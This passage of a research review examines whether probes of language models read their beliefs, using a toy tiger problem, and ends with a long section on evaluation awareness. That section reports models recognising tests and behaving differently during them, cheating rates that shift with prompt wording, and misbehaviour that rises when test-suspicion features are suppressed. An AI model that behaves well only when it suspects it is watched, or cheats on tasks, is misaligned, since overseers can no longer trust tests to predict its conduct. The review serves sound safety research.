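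The researchers applied the test to four medical tasks. Two, on structural heart disease and diabetes, used real patient data. The other two, on fever and crying in children, used probability models built by a pediatrics expert, so the correct probabilities follow from known rules, as in a small POMDP. For each of 200 cases per task, a language model gave the probability that the patient had the condition. In a separate conversation, it chose whether to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer. The researchers repeated this five times per case.

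All 16 combinations of task and model failed the test of independence. To measure how large the failures were, the researchers trained a statistical model to predict the patient's true condition from the stated probability, then added the chosen action as a second input. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the squared error.

| Task | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | Llama-4 Scout | DeepSeek-R1 |
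|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 14.6% | 22.4% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | 11.1% | −3.5% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 5.0% | 1.5% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 30.1% | 0.0% |

The stated probabilities leave out a good deal in the heart disease task and for Llama, but little in most other cases. The two measures sometimes disagree. For DeepSeek on crying, the independence test found a clear dependence, but adding the action made the predictions slightly worse. The statistical model may have missed a real pattern, or the independence test may have detected one too small or irregular to improve the predictions.

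An agent that states random probabilities and takes random actions would pass the independence test, so the researchers added a second test. As the stated probability of disease rises, the choices should shift towards actions that are worth relatively more when the disease is present. The choices clearly shifted this way in nine of the 16 combinations. Six more were compatible with a weaker version of the condition, and only Llama on fever clearly violated it.

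Passing both tests shows less than it might seem to. One example is the Tiger agent that remembers only the last two growls and opens a door when its belief in one side passes 0.9. An experimenter can replace the stated belief with any reading, including the output of a probe.

| Reading | Independence test | Is it the agent's belief? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's belief | Passes | Yes |
| The exact posterior | Passes | No |
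| The agent's belief, always understated | Passes | No |
| A fixed number for each action | Passes | No |
| The latest growl only | Fails | No |

The exact posterior passes the test whatever the agent believes, because the agent's action depends on its history and perhaps on chance, and the posterior already uses everything in the history that bears on the tiger. By the same reasoning, a medical risk calculator that gave the correct probabilities would pass as a language model's "belief" even if the two had no connection.

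When the exact posterior is known, an experimenter can also test whether a reading is the belief the agent acts on. If it is, cases with the same reading should lead to the same choice, apart from chance. The exact posterior for "left" is 0.15 both after "right" and after "left, right, right". The forgetful agent listens after the first history but opens the left-hand door after the second, because it remembers only two growls on the right. Its own belief is 0.15 in the first case and 0.03 in the second, so that belief explains its actions and the exact posterior doesn't.

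Understatement is harder to detect. Suppose the agent states 0.60 when it believes 0.85, and 0.70 when it believes 0.97. It listens in the first case and opens the right-hand door in the second. If the penalty for meeting the tiger is 100, an agent that believed 0.70 shouldn't open the door, but if the penalty is 20, listening at 0.60 and opening at 0.70 are both sensible. The tests make no assumption about what the agent wants, so they can't rule out that it minds the tiger less. An agent that always named the wrong side would also pass, since it might want to meet the tiger. The researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently sophisticated agent could pass while deceiving.

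In the Tiger problem the experimenter sets the rewards, which removes some of this freedom if the agent has learned them. Changing the rewards also helps show whether the agent makes up its stated belief to match its decision. If the penalty rises from 100 to 500, an agent that has heard two growls on the left should switch from opening the door to listening, but its stated belief should stay at 0.97, whereas a made-up number would change with the action. The medical study ran a milder check of this kind by adding to the prompt that the model's probability would be scored by squared error. The probabilities from GPT-5 and DeepSeek changed about as much as they did between repeats of the same prompt, but Llama's changed considerably more.

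## Do the tests carry over to what language models know?

The tests carry over fairly directly when a language model has to infer something hidden from evidence in its prompt, because an experimenter can still compute the exact posterior. They carry over less well to general world knowledge, because nobody can compute what a perfect reasoner would conclude from all of a model's training text, and much of that text expresses false beliefs. Richer toy environments could include some, but not all, of these complications.

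### Recommending flights

*Bayesian Fine-Tuning Yields Language Models That Are as Bayesian as Their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) studied language models that recommend flights to a simulated user. In each of five rounds, the model sees the departure time, duration, number of stops and price of three flights and recommends one. It then sees which flight the user preferred. The user gives each feature a fixed weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. The model never sees the weights. There are at most 625 combinations of them, so a program can compute the exact posterior over the weights after every round and recommend the flight with the highest expected value.

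The researchers compared two versions of the language model Gemma-2 9B. The "Bayes-tuned" model learned from the program's recommendations, and the "answer-tuned" model learned from the flights the user actually preferred. Four rounds of choices often leave the weights uncertain, so even the program picks the user's favorite in the fifth round only 81% of the time. In the remaining fifth or so of cases, the true answer contradicts the best conclusion from the evidence. Training on the program's recommendations removes this noise, just as posterior labels remove it from a probe's training data.

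| Measure | Bayes-tuned | Answer-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Recommends the same flight as the program | 84% | 69% |
| KL divergence of the decoded belief from the posterior after four rounds | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| KL divergence after five rounds | 0.35 | 0.45 |
| Correct response to an edited belief (50% if the model never changes its answer) | 77% | 52% |
| Agreement when the program's formula chooses from the decoded belief | 86% | 78% |

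The Bayes-tuned model's mistakes were also more sensible. When its answer differed from the program's, it gave the option the program ranked last an average probability of 17%, compared with 26% for the answer-tuned model.

The probes were linear and predicted the posterior for each weight separately. A uniform guess would have a divergence of about 0.66 after four rounds, and probes of the untuned model did hardly any better. That model had read the same conversations, so the probes probably weren't themselves computing the weights from a stored record of the user's choices. Some of the remaining divergence of 0.25 may be detail the model doesn't need. The value of a flight is a weighted sum, so the best recommendation depends only on the posterior mean of each of the four weights, while the probes have to predict four whole distributions.

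The probes became less reliable when the evidence changed. In some tests the user chose at random in one or three rounds, which should leave the model less certain. The probes' readings were too confident in these tests, and the Bayes-tuned model's divergence rose to 0.52 and 0.58. Tsvilodub and colleagues suspect that the error came from the probes, which they had fitted on conversations without random choices. Raising the decoded probabilities to the power of 0.2 and rescaling them reduced the divergence to below 0.1. But this adjustment flattens almost any distribution, and the correct beliefs in these tests are fairly flat, so the improvement is weak evidence about what the model believed.

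### Decodable but no longer in use

To test whether the models act on the decoded beliefs, the researchers averaged the model's activations over the 500 training examples in which the posterior most strongly favored a high weight for one feature. They then moved the activations in a new conversation halfway towards this average, at 33 successive tokens and in eight layers. They repeated this for low weights and for the other features. The program's recommendation should change in about a third of cases and stay the same in the others. The 77% and 52% in the table are averages of the model's success rates on these two groups. Random edits of the same size changed almost nothing.

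In the Bayes-tuned model, edits worked best around layers 15 to 22, roughly where the belief first became decodable. Edits in the upper layers had no useful effect, although probes could still decode the belief there. This is likely because the edits changed tokens that follow the user's fourth choice, while the model produces its recommendation at a later token. Once the relevant information has reached that later token, changing the earlier copy makes no difference. Dai and colleagues found an unused copy of the posterior in the early layers of another model, so decoding a belief from the early or upper layers doesn't show that the model uses it there. An unused copy may still be an accurate record of the belief, but a probe fitted to it would miss any later change in the copy the model uses.

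The intervention has some weaknesses. An average over 500 examples contains whatever they have in common, which may include a record of the user's choices as well as a belief about the weights. The researchers also picked the layers and tokens that suited the Bayes-tuned model, which may have put the answer-tuned model at a disadvantage. The result also depends on the language model, since the effect was smaller in Llama-3.1-8B and close to chance in Qwen-2.5-7B.

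To test how well the models turn beliefs into choices, the researchers used the program's own formula to make choices from the decoded beliefs (last row of the table). For the Bayes-tuned model, this raised agreement by only two percentage points, so the model already uses its decoded belief about as well as possible. For the answer-tuned model, it raised agreement by nine points, which suggests that the model encodes more about the user than it uses. For Qwen, the gains were similar, at seven and six points.

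Chattopadhayay and Halder (2026), in *Belief-State Engine*, did the reverse by computing the exact posterior outside a language model, supplying it in the prompt and letting the model choose an action. On the Tiger problem and a simulated network attack, the model earned higher returns this way than when it reasoned from the history or kept track of its beliefs in words. Forming the belief is evidently a large part of the difficulty for a language model, but supplying the posterior doesn't show what the model would have believed without it.

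A transformer doesn't need a running posterior because it can attend to the whole conversation when it answers, whereas a recurrent agent has only its memory state. Tsvilodub and colleagues tested this by blocking parts of the Bayes-tuned model's attention. When the model could use earlier rounds only by passing a summary from each round to the next, its agreement with the program fell from 84% to 56%. When it could gather all the earlier choices at the end but not combine them along the way, agreement fell only to 68%. The model apparently does much of its inference when it answers, so a probe at an earlier token may be looking for a belief that the model hasn't formed yet.

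### A blurred belief about a visible grid

*The belief-action gap in language model agents* measures how far the expected value of an agent's action falls short of that of the best action, given the agent's decoded belief. Suppose an agent in the Tiger problem has one step remaining, and a probe decodes a 0.97 probability that the tiger is behind the left door. Opening the right door has an expected value of +6.7, but the agent listens, which is worth −1, so the gap is 7.7.

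The agent in the study was gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that writes out its reasoning before it acts. It moved through a 9 × 9 grid, shown as text, where it had to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The researchers fitted probes for its position, whether it had the key and whether the door was open, and used its choices to infer how much it valued each state. Averaged over 3,194 moves, the gap fell from 0.467 before reasoning to 0.268 after, while the decoded belief became more spread out (its entropy rose from 1.494 to 2.085). The paper concludes that reasoning can make actions fit beliefs better without making the beliefs sharper.

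However, the whole grid is visible at every step, so the exact posterior gives the true state a probability of 1 and has zero entropy both before and after reasoning. Either the model is unsure of something it can see, or the probe misreads the model. Several results suggest that the probe is at fault. On states not used in its training, the probe identified the exact square 34.8% of the time before reasoning and 13.1% after. When the researchers asked the model directly about neighboring squares in 15 states, it identified every wall correctly, while the probe was wrong in up to 27% of cases for a given direction. The model answered in a separate run, so it may have worked out the answers afresh, but it could clearly read the grid.

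A blurred reading also tends to shrink the gap. If the Tiger probe gives 0.85 instead of 0.97, listening becomes the best action, and the gap falls from 7.7 to zero without any change in the agent. Averaging over more states generally brings the actions' values closer together, so some of the fall from 0.467 to 0.268 may come from the probe. The estimated values are also a weak point, since before reasoning they predicted only 29.2% of the model's moves on new states, compared with 25% for guessing among four directions. Scoring each move at the true state would remove the blur, and hiding part of the grid would give the agent something to be unsure about.

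The study's interventions are easier to interpret. Adding a sentence to the model's reasoning saying its second-favorite move was correct usually switched its choice. This happened in 62.5% of cases even when the model had been at least 95% confident in the move it would otherwise have made. Steering its activations towards a move worked 3.6% of the time, no better than a random edit. Replacing all the activations at the last 12 tokens of reasoning redirected 20.8% of choices. A model that reasons in writing can keep its conclusions in the text and reread them, so activations at a few tokens may hold only part of the information it uses.

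### Rules and cards

*When Should Models Change Their Minds?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) introduced BeliefTrack, a benchmark in which the correct belief is the set of hypotheses that the evidence has not ruled out. In one of its two tasks, a hidden rule decides whether a triple of numbers gets a "yes" or a "no". Suppose the candidate rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum exceeds 10, and that they lie within 5 of one another. A "no" for (3, 8, 1) rules out the sum rule, and a "yes" for (−1, 7, 8) then rules out the range rule, leaving only the ascending rule. The other task is to find a fault in an electrical circuit from instrument readings.

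The benchmark tests whether a model keeps its belief when new evidence is redundant, revises it after a correction, and ignores irrelevant remarks. A model fails a test if it makes any mistake in three attempts, and Qwen2.5-7B failed 97–99% of the tests. Reinforcement learning that rewarded overlap with the correct set reduced failures by 70.9% on average across the models and tasks. Some of the improvement carried over to new tasks. After Qwen2.5-7B was trained only on number rules, its rate of wrongly changing a settled belief about circuits fell from 99% to 6%.

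The paper's "probing" means asking the model to rank the hypotheses, which produces a second kind of report instead of reading activations. Sometimes the model ranked a surviving hypothesis first and then left it out of its answer, so the two reports disagreed. The researchers also intervened on activations by adding the average difference between those of the trained and untrained models. This reduced failures by 46.1% on average, but the added direction may make the model follow evidence more carefully in general without encoding a particular belief.

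The poker model in *Emergent World Beliefs* is a small transformer trained on about two million simulated hands. A nonlinear probe predicts equity, a simulation-based estimate of a player's chance of winning, which stands in for a posterior over the hidden cards. The probe's predictions had a correlation of 0.59 with these estimates and accounted for about a third of their variation. Equity is a single number, so very different beliefs about an opponent's hand can produce the same value. It was also most decodable in the earliest layers, where a nonlinear probe could do much of the calculation from the visible cards. The paper doesn't compare the equity result with one from an untrained network, so it is weak evidence that the model has beliefs about what it cannot see.

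### No agreed prior and no complete list

In all these tasks, the experimenter sets the rules, including the starting probability of each possibility. The usual 0.85 probability that the tiger is on the left after one growl there assumes even odds at the start. If the tiger is on the left only a fifth of the time, the probability after the same growl is 0.59. No rule determines the right starting probability for a question such as whether a disputed historical event took place.

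Changes in belief are easier to test than levels of belief. One growl on the left adds 1.73 to the log odds from either starting point. An experimenter could tell a language model the result of a medical test with known error rates and check whether its decoded log odds move by the right amount, without deciding what it should have believed before. BeliefTrack also avoids having to choose a prior, because evidence that contradicts a rule eliminates it whatever its prior probability was. The correct set of remaining rules is the same for every prior that gives each rule some chance, but comparing a model's answers with that set doesn't test whether it has the right degree of confidence in each remaining rule.

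A missing possibility is harder to deal with. Suppose that in a tenth of rounds there is no tiger and a recording plays growls from a random side.

| Growls so far | Tiger on the left | Tiger on the right | No tiger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| Left, right | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| Left, right, left, right | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

An experimenter who had never thought of the recording would calculate even odds for left and right after both of the last two histories. A probe could match those odds perfectly and still miss the agent's growing belief that there is no tiger. A toy environment can include this problem if the probe's designer doesn't know the full list of states and someone else scores the probe, but nobody can do that scoring for a language model.

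One response is to look for beliefs without starting from a list. Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, searched Gemma-2-9B for groups of features whose activations fill a triangle or a similar shape, as beliefs do in Mess3. On a small transformer trained on five known hidden processes, the method recovered all five, with an average R² of 0.61. In Gemma it found 13 candidates. For five of them, the position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did. Steering supported only one of those five. Its corners seemed to represent first-, second- and third-person text, and its score of 0.419 was not far above the 0.358 of a randomly assembled group. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary and notes that ordinary text has no correct labels for checking such variables.

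### Facts stored in training

A Tiger agent infers the tiger's location from growls in the current episode, whereas a language model's knowledge of the capital of France comes from training and is stored in its weights. The prompt may contain no evidence about the capital, in which case there is no history from which to compute a posterior.

Toy agents also store facts in their weights, such as how reliable growls are. An experimenter could test this kind of knowledge by adding many named houses to the Tiger problem, each with its own fixed chance that the tiger is on the left, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The training log would record where the tiger was on each visit. If the agent visited a house twice and the tiger was on the left both times, the probability that it will be on the left next time is 3/4. After 20 such visits, it is 21/22, or about 0.95. The experimenter would give the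 trained agent a house's name and probe it before it hears any growls. This would show how well a method reads both facts that came up rarely in training and facts that came up often.

The comparison would be less reliable than in the usual test, because gradient descent is not designed to apply Bayes' rule to a training set. An agent might remember nothing about a house it visited twice, and a probe that gave 0.5 for that house would then be right about the agent's belief. The experimenter could check by watching which door the agent opens without listening first.

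Fine-tuning gives experimenters similar control over part of what a language model has learned. *Social Priors* (2026) fitted a truth probe to Qwen3-32B, then applied it unchanged to copies of the model that had each been fine-tuned on one of four descriptions of their world. If a copy accepts its own description, the probe's readings should fall for negated claims from that description and rise for negated claims from the others. This happened in all 12 cases that could be tested. The test is useful for checking whether a belief shifted in the expected direction, but it doesn't provide a correct probability to compare the readings with. For facts learned in ordinary training, the clearest lesson that has carried over so far is that a probe can decode a quantity accurately but fail to steer the model, as Emneby and colleagues found for birth years in Llama-2-7B.

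### Other people's beliefs

A language model learns to predict what people write, including when they are wrong. Representing the beliefs of many different writers would help it do this, so a probe for truth may pick up some of those beliefs.

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures and probed it on false statements that the figures' contemporaries would have accepted, and on others about the same topics that they would have rejected. Darwin's contemporaries, for example, would have accepted that a luminiferous aether transmits light. On a scale where false statements average 0 and true ones average 1, training the model on in-character answers raised the readings for the accepted falsehoods by only 0.05. The training changed what the model said much more than how it represented the facts.

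Still, the characters' beliefs had some effect on the probe's readings. For all 15 characters, both prompting and in-character training left the accepted falsehoods with higher readings relative to the rejected ones. The accepted falsehoods were at 0.43 after training, so they must have been at about 0.38 before it, already well above the average false statement. This may be because the probe responds partly to whether people have believed a claim. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that it may track something like how likely a statement is to appear in text.

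A richer toy problem could include this by extending the Tiger test with an evaluator who can't hear clicks. Several witnesses would each hear some of the reports, and the agent would earn points for predicting what each witness will say next. The experimenter can compute a posterior for every witness. Quirky models have only one character, Bob, whereas this agent would have to keep track of several witnesses' beliefs, separately from its own, in the same episode.

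In the toy environment, the agent's choice of door shows which belief is its own, but a language model trained only to predict text makes no such choice. It might represent what each writer believes without having a view of its own, in which case a method for reading its beliefs would have nothing definite to find. Further training as an assistant teaches the model to answer questions in its own voice, but those answers are the reports that ELK is supposed to check.

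### Concepts that do not match

The experimenter who writes the rules of a reinforcement-learning environment also names its states, and the probe's labels use those names. A language model may divide the world into different categories.

*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) describes a test whose hidden states have no obvious human meaning. While Gemma-2-2B generated ordinary text, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated directions. A hidden Markov process set the direction, which stayed the same 95% of the time and otherwise moved to a neighbor on a ring. Because the process and Gemma's token probabilities are known, one can compute the exact posterior over the eight states after every token. Jerpelea then trained a small transformer on the text alone.

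A linear probe of this transformer predicted the posterior with an R² of 0.49. The probe's most probable state was correct 57.7% of the time, compared with 76.2% for the exact posterior. For a control transformer, trained on text in which the process jumped to any other state at random, the R² on the same documents was 0.41. Most of the score therefore comes from detecting the traces of each direction, and only about 0.08 from information about how the states follow one another. The experiment still extends the method to realistic text and to variables that people would not think to name.

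It doesn't test translation, though, because Jerpelea planted the states and so had labels for them. Suppose that in training every animal that growls also bites, and the evaluator calls such an animal a tiger. The agent keeps separate probabilities for growling and biting. Later it meets a stuffed tiger with a loudspeaker inside and assigns 0.99 to growling and 0.02 to biting. The exact posterior gives the correct probabilities for growling and biting, but not for "tiger", because nobody has decided whether the word requires biting. A toy experiment could show how a probe extends the word to such cases, and whether two equally accurate probes extend it differently, but the evaluator would have to decide what the word requires before the experiment could show which extension is right.

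### Beliefs that change with the role

In the usual Tiger problem, the agent has the same task throughout. But a language model may play several characters in one conversation, and a direction in its activations can mean different things for different characters.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe for factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. They included examples in which the model had been told to give opposite answers, so that the probe would not simply follow what the model was about to say. Then they replayed a conversation in which the model praises the spiritual power of chakras and ends up describing itself as a god. The model's accuracy on questions about chakras fell from 77.8% to zero, and the probe's readings on those questions reversed, while its readings on basic science mostly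 stayed the same. CCS also usually did worse than chance on questions about a conversation's topic.

When a script had two copies of the model argue opposite sides, the readings switched back and forth with the speaker. Lampinen and colleagues take this as a sign that the model is playing roles and has not changed what it knows. Stories that were clearly science fiction had much less effect. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) suggests that probes might generalize better if they targeted the character a model has adopted. Some training seems to change more than the role a model plays. Sturgeon and colleagues studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. They found that false claims about historical atrocities rose by 0.28 on their scale, and that the models defended false claims 56% of the time when challenged.

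Small agents may not show these effects by themselves. The reversals were weaker in a 12-billion-parameter version of Gemma and almost absent in one with 4 billion. But an experimenter can make a role part of the task. Suppose a bell signals the Tiger agent to act as a character who thinks growls always come from the wrong door, and the agent is rewarded for opening the door the character would open. After two growls on the left, the exact posterior for "left" is 0.97, while the character's belief is 0.03. A second bell then restores the normal rewards, and the agent must act without hearing another growl.

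If the agent opens the right-hand door after the role ends, it kept the information it needed while playing the role, and a probe that gave 0.03 during that time was reading the character's belief rather than the agent's. If it opens the left-hand door, the role may have changed the agent's own belief, and 0.03 may have been a correct reading. An experimenter can also end a language model's role and ask again, but can't set the reward for the answer or be sure that the model has stopped playing a role.

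## Can the tests reach a model's knowledge of its own situation?

Situational awareness is a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. A language model may know, for example, that it is an AI system or which company trained it. Most of this knowledge is hard to score, but developers do know whether they are testing a model or people are really using it. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the difference evaluation awareness. It matters because tests are supposed to predict how a model will behave in real use, and a model that recognizes a test may behave differently during it.

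### Asking and probing

The simplest method is to ask the model. *Large language models often know when they are being evaluated* (Needham and colleagues, 2025) had models classify transcripts as coming from a test or from real use. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) gives the results as an AUROC of about 0.83 for leading models and 0.92 for people. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran a similar test on 37 open-weight models with 500 chat transcripts. Twenty-four models did better than chance, and the best, Qwen3-14B, scored 0.714. Training to follow instructions added 0.05 to 0.17 to a model's score, while a tenfold increase in parameters added about 0.07.

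A model can recognize a test in a transcript without believing that it is being tested itself, and asking it about its own situation may make it suspect a test. In *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) therefore read the activations of Llama-3.3-70B. They gave it questions about whether it was in an evaluation, with "yes" or "no" already filled in, and used the average difference between the activations at the two answers as a probe. On labeled prompts the probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for random directions and 0.584 for a classifier that used only the prompt's length. They chose the layer by its score on the same prompts, which inflates the result a little but is very unlikely to explain the 0.3 gap between the probe and random directions.

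The probe also classified most existing tests for deception as test-like. It flagged 37% of prompts in one dataset, 81% and 94% in two others, and 100% in a set about insider trading.

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, built similar probes for six open-weight models. Each model's probe had an AUROC above 0.7 at its best layer. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no suspicion of a test. The probe's reading for a prompt was almost unrelated to whether the model mentioned a test, though mentions were so rare that there was little to predict. Pushing the activations towards the "evaluation" end of the probe's direction did make models mention tests more often, so the direction can influence what a model says even though the readings poorly predict when it will mention a test.

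### Prompts that look like tests

A probe may respond to a prompt's format. Benchmark questions are often multiple-choice and real requests are usually chatty, so a probe that detects multiple-choice questions will seem to detect tests. To separate format from origin, Devbunova rewrote real users' requests as benchmark questions and took casual opening lines from a dialogue test. The table shows how often probes of Llama-3.1-8B classified each kind of prompt as an evaluation.

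| Prompt | Origin | Probe fitted on the first and third rows | Probe fitted on all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Test | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Casual opening lines | Test | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Users' requests | Real use | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Users' requests in benchmark format | Real use | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The first probe is clearly a format detector. The second may only have learned to recognize the datasets, although Devbunova concludes that it has learned the real distinction. All its real-use prompts came from one collection of chats, and its test prompts came from others. It flagged every casual opening line as a test, although a single line of everyday dialogue gives little reason to suspect one.

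The models' own judgments also depend on format. When Nayan and colleagues used Devbunova's four kinds of prompt, the score of Gemma-2-9B fell from 0.676 to 0.508, which is close to guessing. The probes of Nguyen and colleagues and of Heidari and colleagues are less exposed to this problem, because the researchers fitted them on statements about testing rather than benchmark questions. But Heidari and colleagues tested how well theirs separated benchmark prompts from real chats, so format may still have helped.

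### From awareness to behavior

A model could believe that it is in a test and behave exactly as it would otherwise. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) studied agents that come across a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. All six models handled these situations worse in evaluations than in comparable real use. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation measured did. Correct and incorrect descriptions shifted its success rate in opposite directions.

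This may explain a result that peralice (2026) describes as tentative in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*. Adding a line to the prompt cut the cheating rate of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a task from 34% to 7%, while the earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line said that the task was part of a benchmark, but it also revealed the objective by saying that the benchmark measured agents' behavior.

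A model can change its behavior after a remark about testing for reasons other than believing that it is being tested. Nayan and colleagues sent harmful requests to 35 models, which complied 18.0% of the time on average. Telling the models that a grader would assess the answer lowered compliance to 13.2%, and telling them that the situation was real lowered it to 12.2%. These nearly opposite claims had almost the same effect, so a belief about being in a test can't explain most of the drop. Perhaps either remark makes models more careful.

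Interventions give more direct evidence. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by FAR.AI, reports that when Anthropic suppressed features for fake or suspicious content in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more. The model may have been behaving better because it suspected a test, but suppressing these features could also have made it less wary in general.

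Developers now report evaluation awareness when they release a model. For Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had a judge use readings of the model's activations to score audit transcripts from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of transcripts scored that high, compared with 36% for Claude Opus 5.5. It adds that Anthropic gave little indication of how much the awareness changed the model's behavior, or in which direction.

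OpenAI's models show a similar trend. Forkast reported that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found evaluation awareness in 41.1% of samples from GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort. Apollo therefore concluded, as quoted in Transformer, that low rates of misbehavior in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment. According to Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra.

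A high rate of awareness during tests doesn't establish that a model can recognize them, because a model that suspected a test in every conversation would score 100%. Developers also need to measure how often the model suspects a test in real use.

### How common are tests?

The question fits a POMDP easily. The environment state includes one extra fact, "evaluation" or "real use", which stays fixed for the whole episode. The agent can't observe it directly but does observe cues. Suppose a banner appears at the start of 20% of evaluations and 1% of real episodes. The banner is 20 times likelier in an evaluation, so by Bayes' rule

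odds of an evaluation after the banner = 20 × odds before it

The odds before the banner depend on the base rate, which is the share of all episodes that are evaluations.

| Share of episodes that are evaluations | Odds before the banner | Probability of an evaluation after the banner |
|---|---|---|
| One in two | 1 to 1 | 0.95 |
| One in ten | 1 to 9 | 0.69 |
| One in a hundred | 1 to 99 | 0.17 |

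When evaluations are rare, most banners appear in real episodes, even though few real episodes have one. A second cue of the same strength would raise the probability of an evaluation from 0.17 to 0.80, but only if the two cues were independent. In real prompts, multiple-choice format and formal language often occur together, so treating them as separate evidence would make a reasoner overconfident.

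Suppose an agent has trained in a setting where one episode in a hundred is an evaluation, and after seeing a banner it correctly assigns a probability of 0.17 to being in one. An experimenter fits a probe on equal numbers of evaluations and real episodes, with the true type as the label. In this balanced set, 95% of the memory states that follow a banner come from evaluations, so the probe learns to output 0.95 for them. It gives the same output when evaluations are rare, because the memory states are the same. The probe then overstates both the exact posterior and the agent's belief by 0.78.

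An experimenter who knows the base rate can correct the output by subtracting 4.6, the logarithm of 99, from its log odds. This turns 0.95 into 0.17 whatever the agent believes, so the corrected figure is not evidence that the agent believes the probability is 0.17.

The published scores can't reveal this error. AUROC depends only on how a probe ranks prompts, and adding the same amount to every log odds leaves the ranking unchanged. Nguyen and colleagues chose their probe's threshold to maximize the share of tests classified correctly plus the share of real prompts classified correctly. This sum gives both kinds of prompt equal weight, however rare tests are. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same rule. These methods measure whether activations distinguish tests from real use, but not the probability the model assigns to being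 tested.

Nobody knows the right base rate of tests for a deployed model. Developers produce nearly all of a model's conversations before release and very few afterward, but the model may be unable to tell whether it has been released. The rate also varies with the subject. Requests for recipes are almost always real, while a scenario in which an AI trader receives an illegal tip is almost always a test. A model that was nearly certain the insider-trading prompts were a test may therefore have been right.

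Developers can still weaken the cues. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI describes testing a new model on real conversations from an earlier deployment, after removing details that identify the users. If the test were indistinguishable from real use, every cue would be equally likely in both, and a perfect reasoner would assign a probability to being tested equal to the base rate of tests, which is above zero.

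### Separating text, belief and behavior

A probe that seems to detect evaluation awareness may have found a feature of test-like text, a belief that this is a test, or such a belief that also affects what the model does. Experiments on a toy agent can distinguish these three cases. Suppose the agent works at two sites, which it can tell apart. Half of the episodes at the first site are evaluations, compared with 1% at the second. An evaluation begins with a banner 20% of the time, a tone 20% of the time and neither 60% of the time. A real episode begins with a banner 1% of the time, a tone 1% of the time and neither 98% of the time. After finishing its work, the agent can write a report, which earns it one point in an evaluation and loses it one point in a real episode. It should therefore write the report only if it thinks the episode is more likely than not to be an evaluation.

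The experimenter first checks that the agent has learned this. After a banner, it should write the report at the first site and skip it at the second. The experimenter then fits a probe at the first site, using only episodes without a tone, labeled with the true type. The same probe is then applied unchanged elsewhere.

| What the probe has found | Banner, first site | Tone, first site | Banner, second site |
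|---|---|---|---|
| The banner | 0.95 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Any cue that suggests a test | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| The agent's belief | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.17 |

The tone identifies a probe that recognizes only one format, as Devbunova's rewritten prompts did. Such a probe gives 0.38, the correct figure for an episode with neither cue. The second site identifies a probe that tracks a more general sense that something looks like a test. None of the language-model studies has an equivalent control, because it requires two settings in which the same cue should produce beliefs that differ by a known amount.

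To find out whether the belief changes behavior, the experimenter can train a second agent whose report earns the same reward in both kinds of episode, but which also earns a point for naming which kind it was in. This agent needs the belief as much as the first one does, but its reward for the report does not depend on it. Editing the belief from 0.17 to 0.95 should make the first agent write a report. In the second agent, the same edit should change the answer about the episode but not the report.

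Nguyen and colleagues tried a similar edit on Llama after using prompts to lower its accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the loss, while adding a sentence about being in deployment to the prompt recovered 83%. The researchers suggest that the model wasn't using the representation the probe had found. The added sentence may have changed a belief stored elsewhere, or the model may have treated it as a new instruction.

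### Can a small agent know what it is?

Such toys are useful because they isolate mistakes that researchers have already made, or could easily make, with language models, such as confusing what a test looks like with a model's belief that it is being tested. Hsu and Arnesen's results suggest that what a model thinks a test measures matters more than whether it suspects one. An experimenter could also study this in a toy by replacing "evaluation" with two states, a test of speed and a test of care, and checking whether a method can tell which one the agent believes it is in.

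The case against these tests is that a toy agent acquires its knowledge differently from a language model. The agent learns what a banner means from thousands of episodes whose rewards depended on the answer. A language model is trained on text about benchmarks, AI companies and safety testing, and has to infer that these descriptions apply to the conversation it is in. Heidari and colleagues found that Olmo models distinguished tests from real use to some extent even before their training as assistants, which suggests that part of this knowledge comes from general text. The toy agent has no text about agents like itself to learn from. It treats "evaluation" as another hidden fact, like the tiger's location, and only the experimenter thinks of it as a fact about the agent.

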